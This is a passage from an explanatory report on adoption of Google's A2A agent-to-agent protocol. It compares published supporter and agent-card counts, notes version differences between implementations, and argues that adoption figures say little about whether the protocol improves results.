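A2A has strong institutional backing. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it that August. In August 2026 it joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs. The Agentic AI Foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data.

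A2A Protocol's announcement *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claims that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that it is in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. It also lists built-in support in the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It does not give the number of tasks agents complete over A2A, which would be a more direct measure of use.

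Published counts of supporters differ. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation announced more than 150 supporting organisations, while Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), from the same month, gives a figure of over 100 technology companies. The two may have counted different kinds of supporter.

Published agent cards are easier for an outsider to count. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue on the website APIs.io, reports cards from 421 providers and counts 258 of them as conforming to version 1.0. The second figure is doubtful because the catalogue treats the field "supportedInterfaces" as an error, although version 1.0 requires it, so some correct cards may have failed.

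By November, Lane referred to 934 conformant cards (*X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish*, 2026). The increase may reflect new cards, a wider search or different grading. A card is also weak evidence of a working agent, because most of the companies in Lane's series publish a generic one-skill card that their documentation host serves (*OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, 2026).

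*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), an article in the advertising trade press, gives a much lower estimate. According to a picture caption dated 12 November, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The caption does not name the firms or define "use", which could mean anything from publishing a card to running a product on the protocol. Readers therefore cannot check the figure or compare it with the 150 supporters, and it deserves little weight.

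Organisations that use A2A may be using different versions. Microsoft updated its .NET agent software to version 1.0 in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026). The A2A project's JavaScript tools followed in July, four months after the specification. Corti's *What is the A2A Protocol* states that the company's interface implements version 0.3. The versions differ in details that programs depend on, such as the names of task states, so two products that support A2A may still need a compatibility layer to communicate.

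### Why adoption is not evidence of better results

About twenty of Eon's specialists run inside one service and call each other as ordinary functions. Eon moved only three kinds of agent behind A2A: one with sensitive credentials, one with its own release schedule, and agents that customers build themselves. It could have written a private interface for each of the first two, but the customers' agents needed a standard interface that neither side had written specifically for the other.

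These reasons concern ownership, security and maintenance, and do not imply that a model answers more accurately when its message arrives in an A2A envelope. A company may also adopt A2A because its cloud provider already supports it or its customers ask for it. Equally, low adoption would not show that A2A works badly, since a company that owns both ends of every handoff has less need of it.

Adoption figures also group together the designs a researcher would want to compare. One A2A user may send typed records with a source for every value while another sends paragraphs of prose, and both count as adopters of the same standard. Measuring the protocol's effect on results would require running the same models on the same tasks with and without it. The LDP study did this with A2A on a small scale and found no clear difference in quality.
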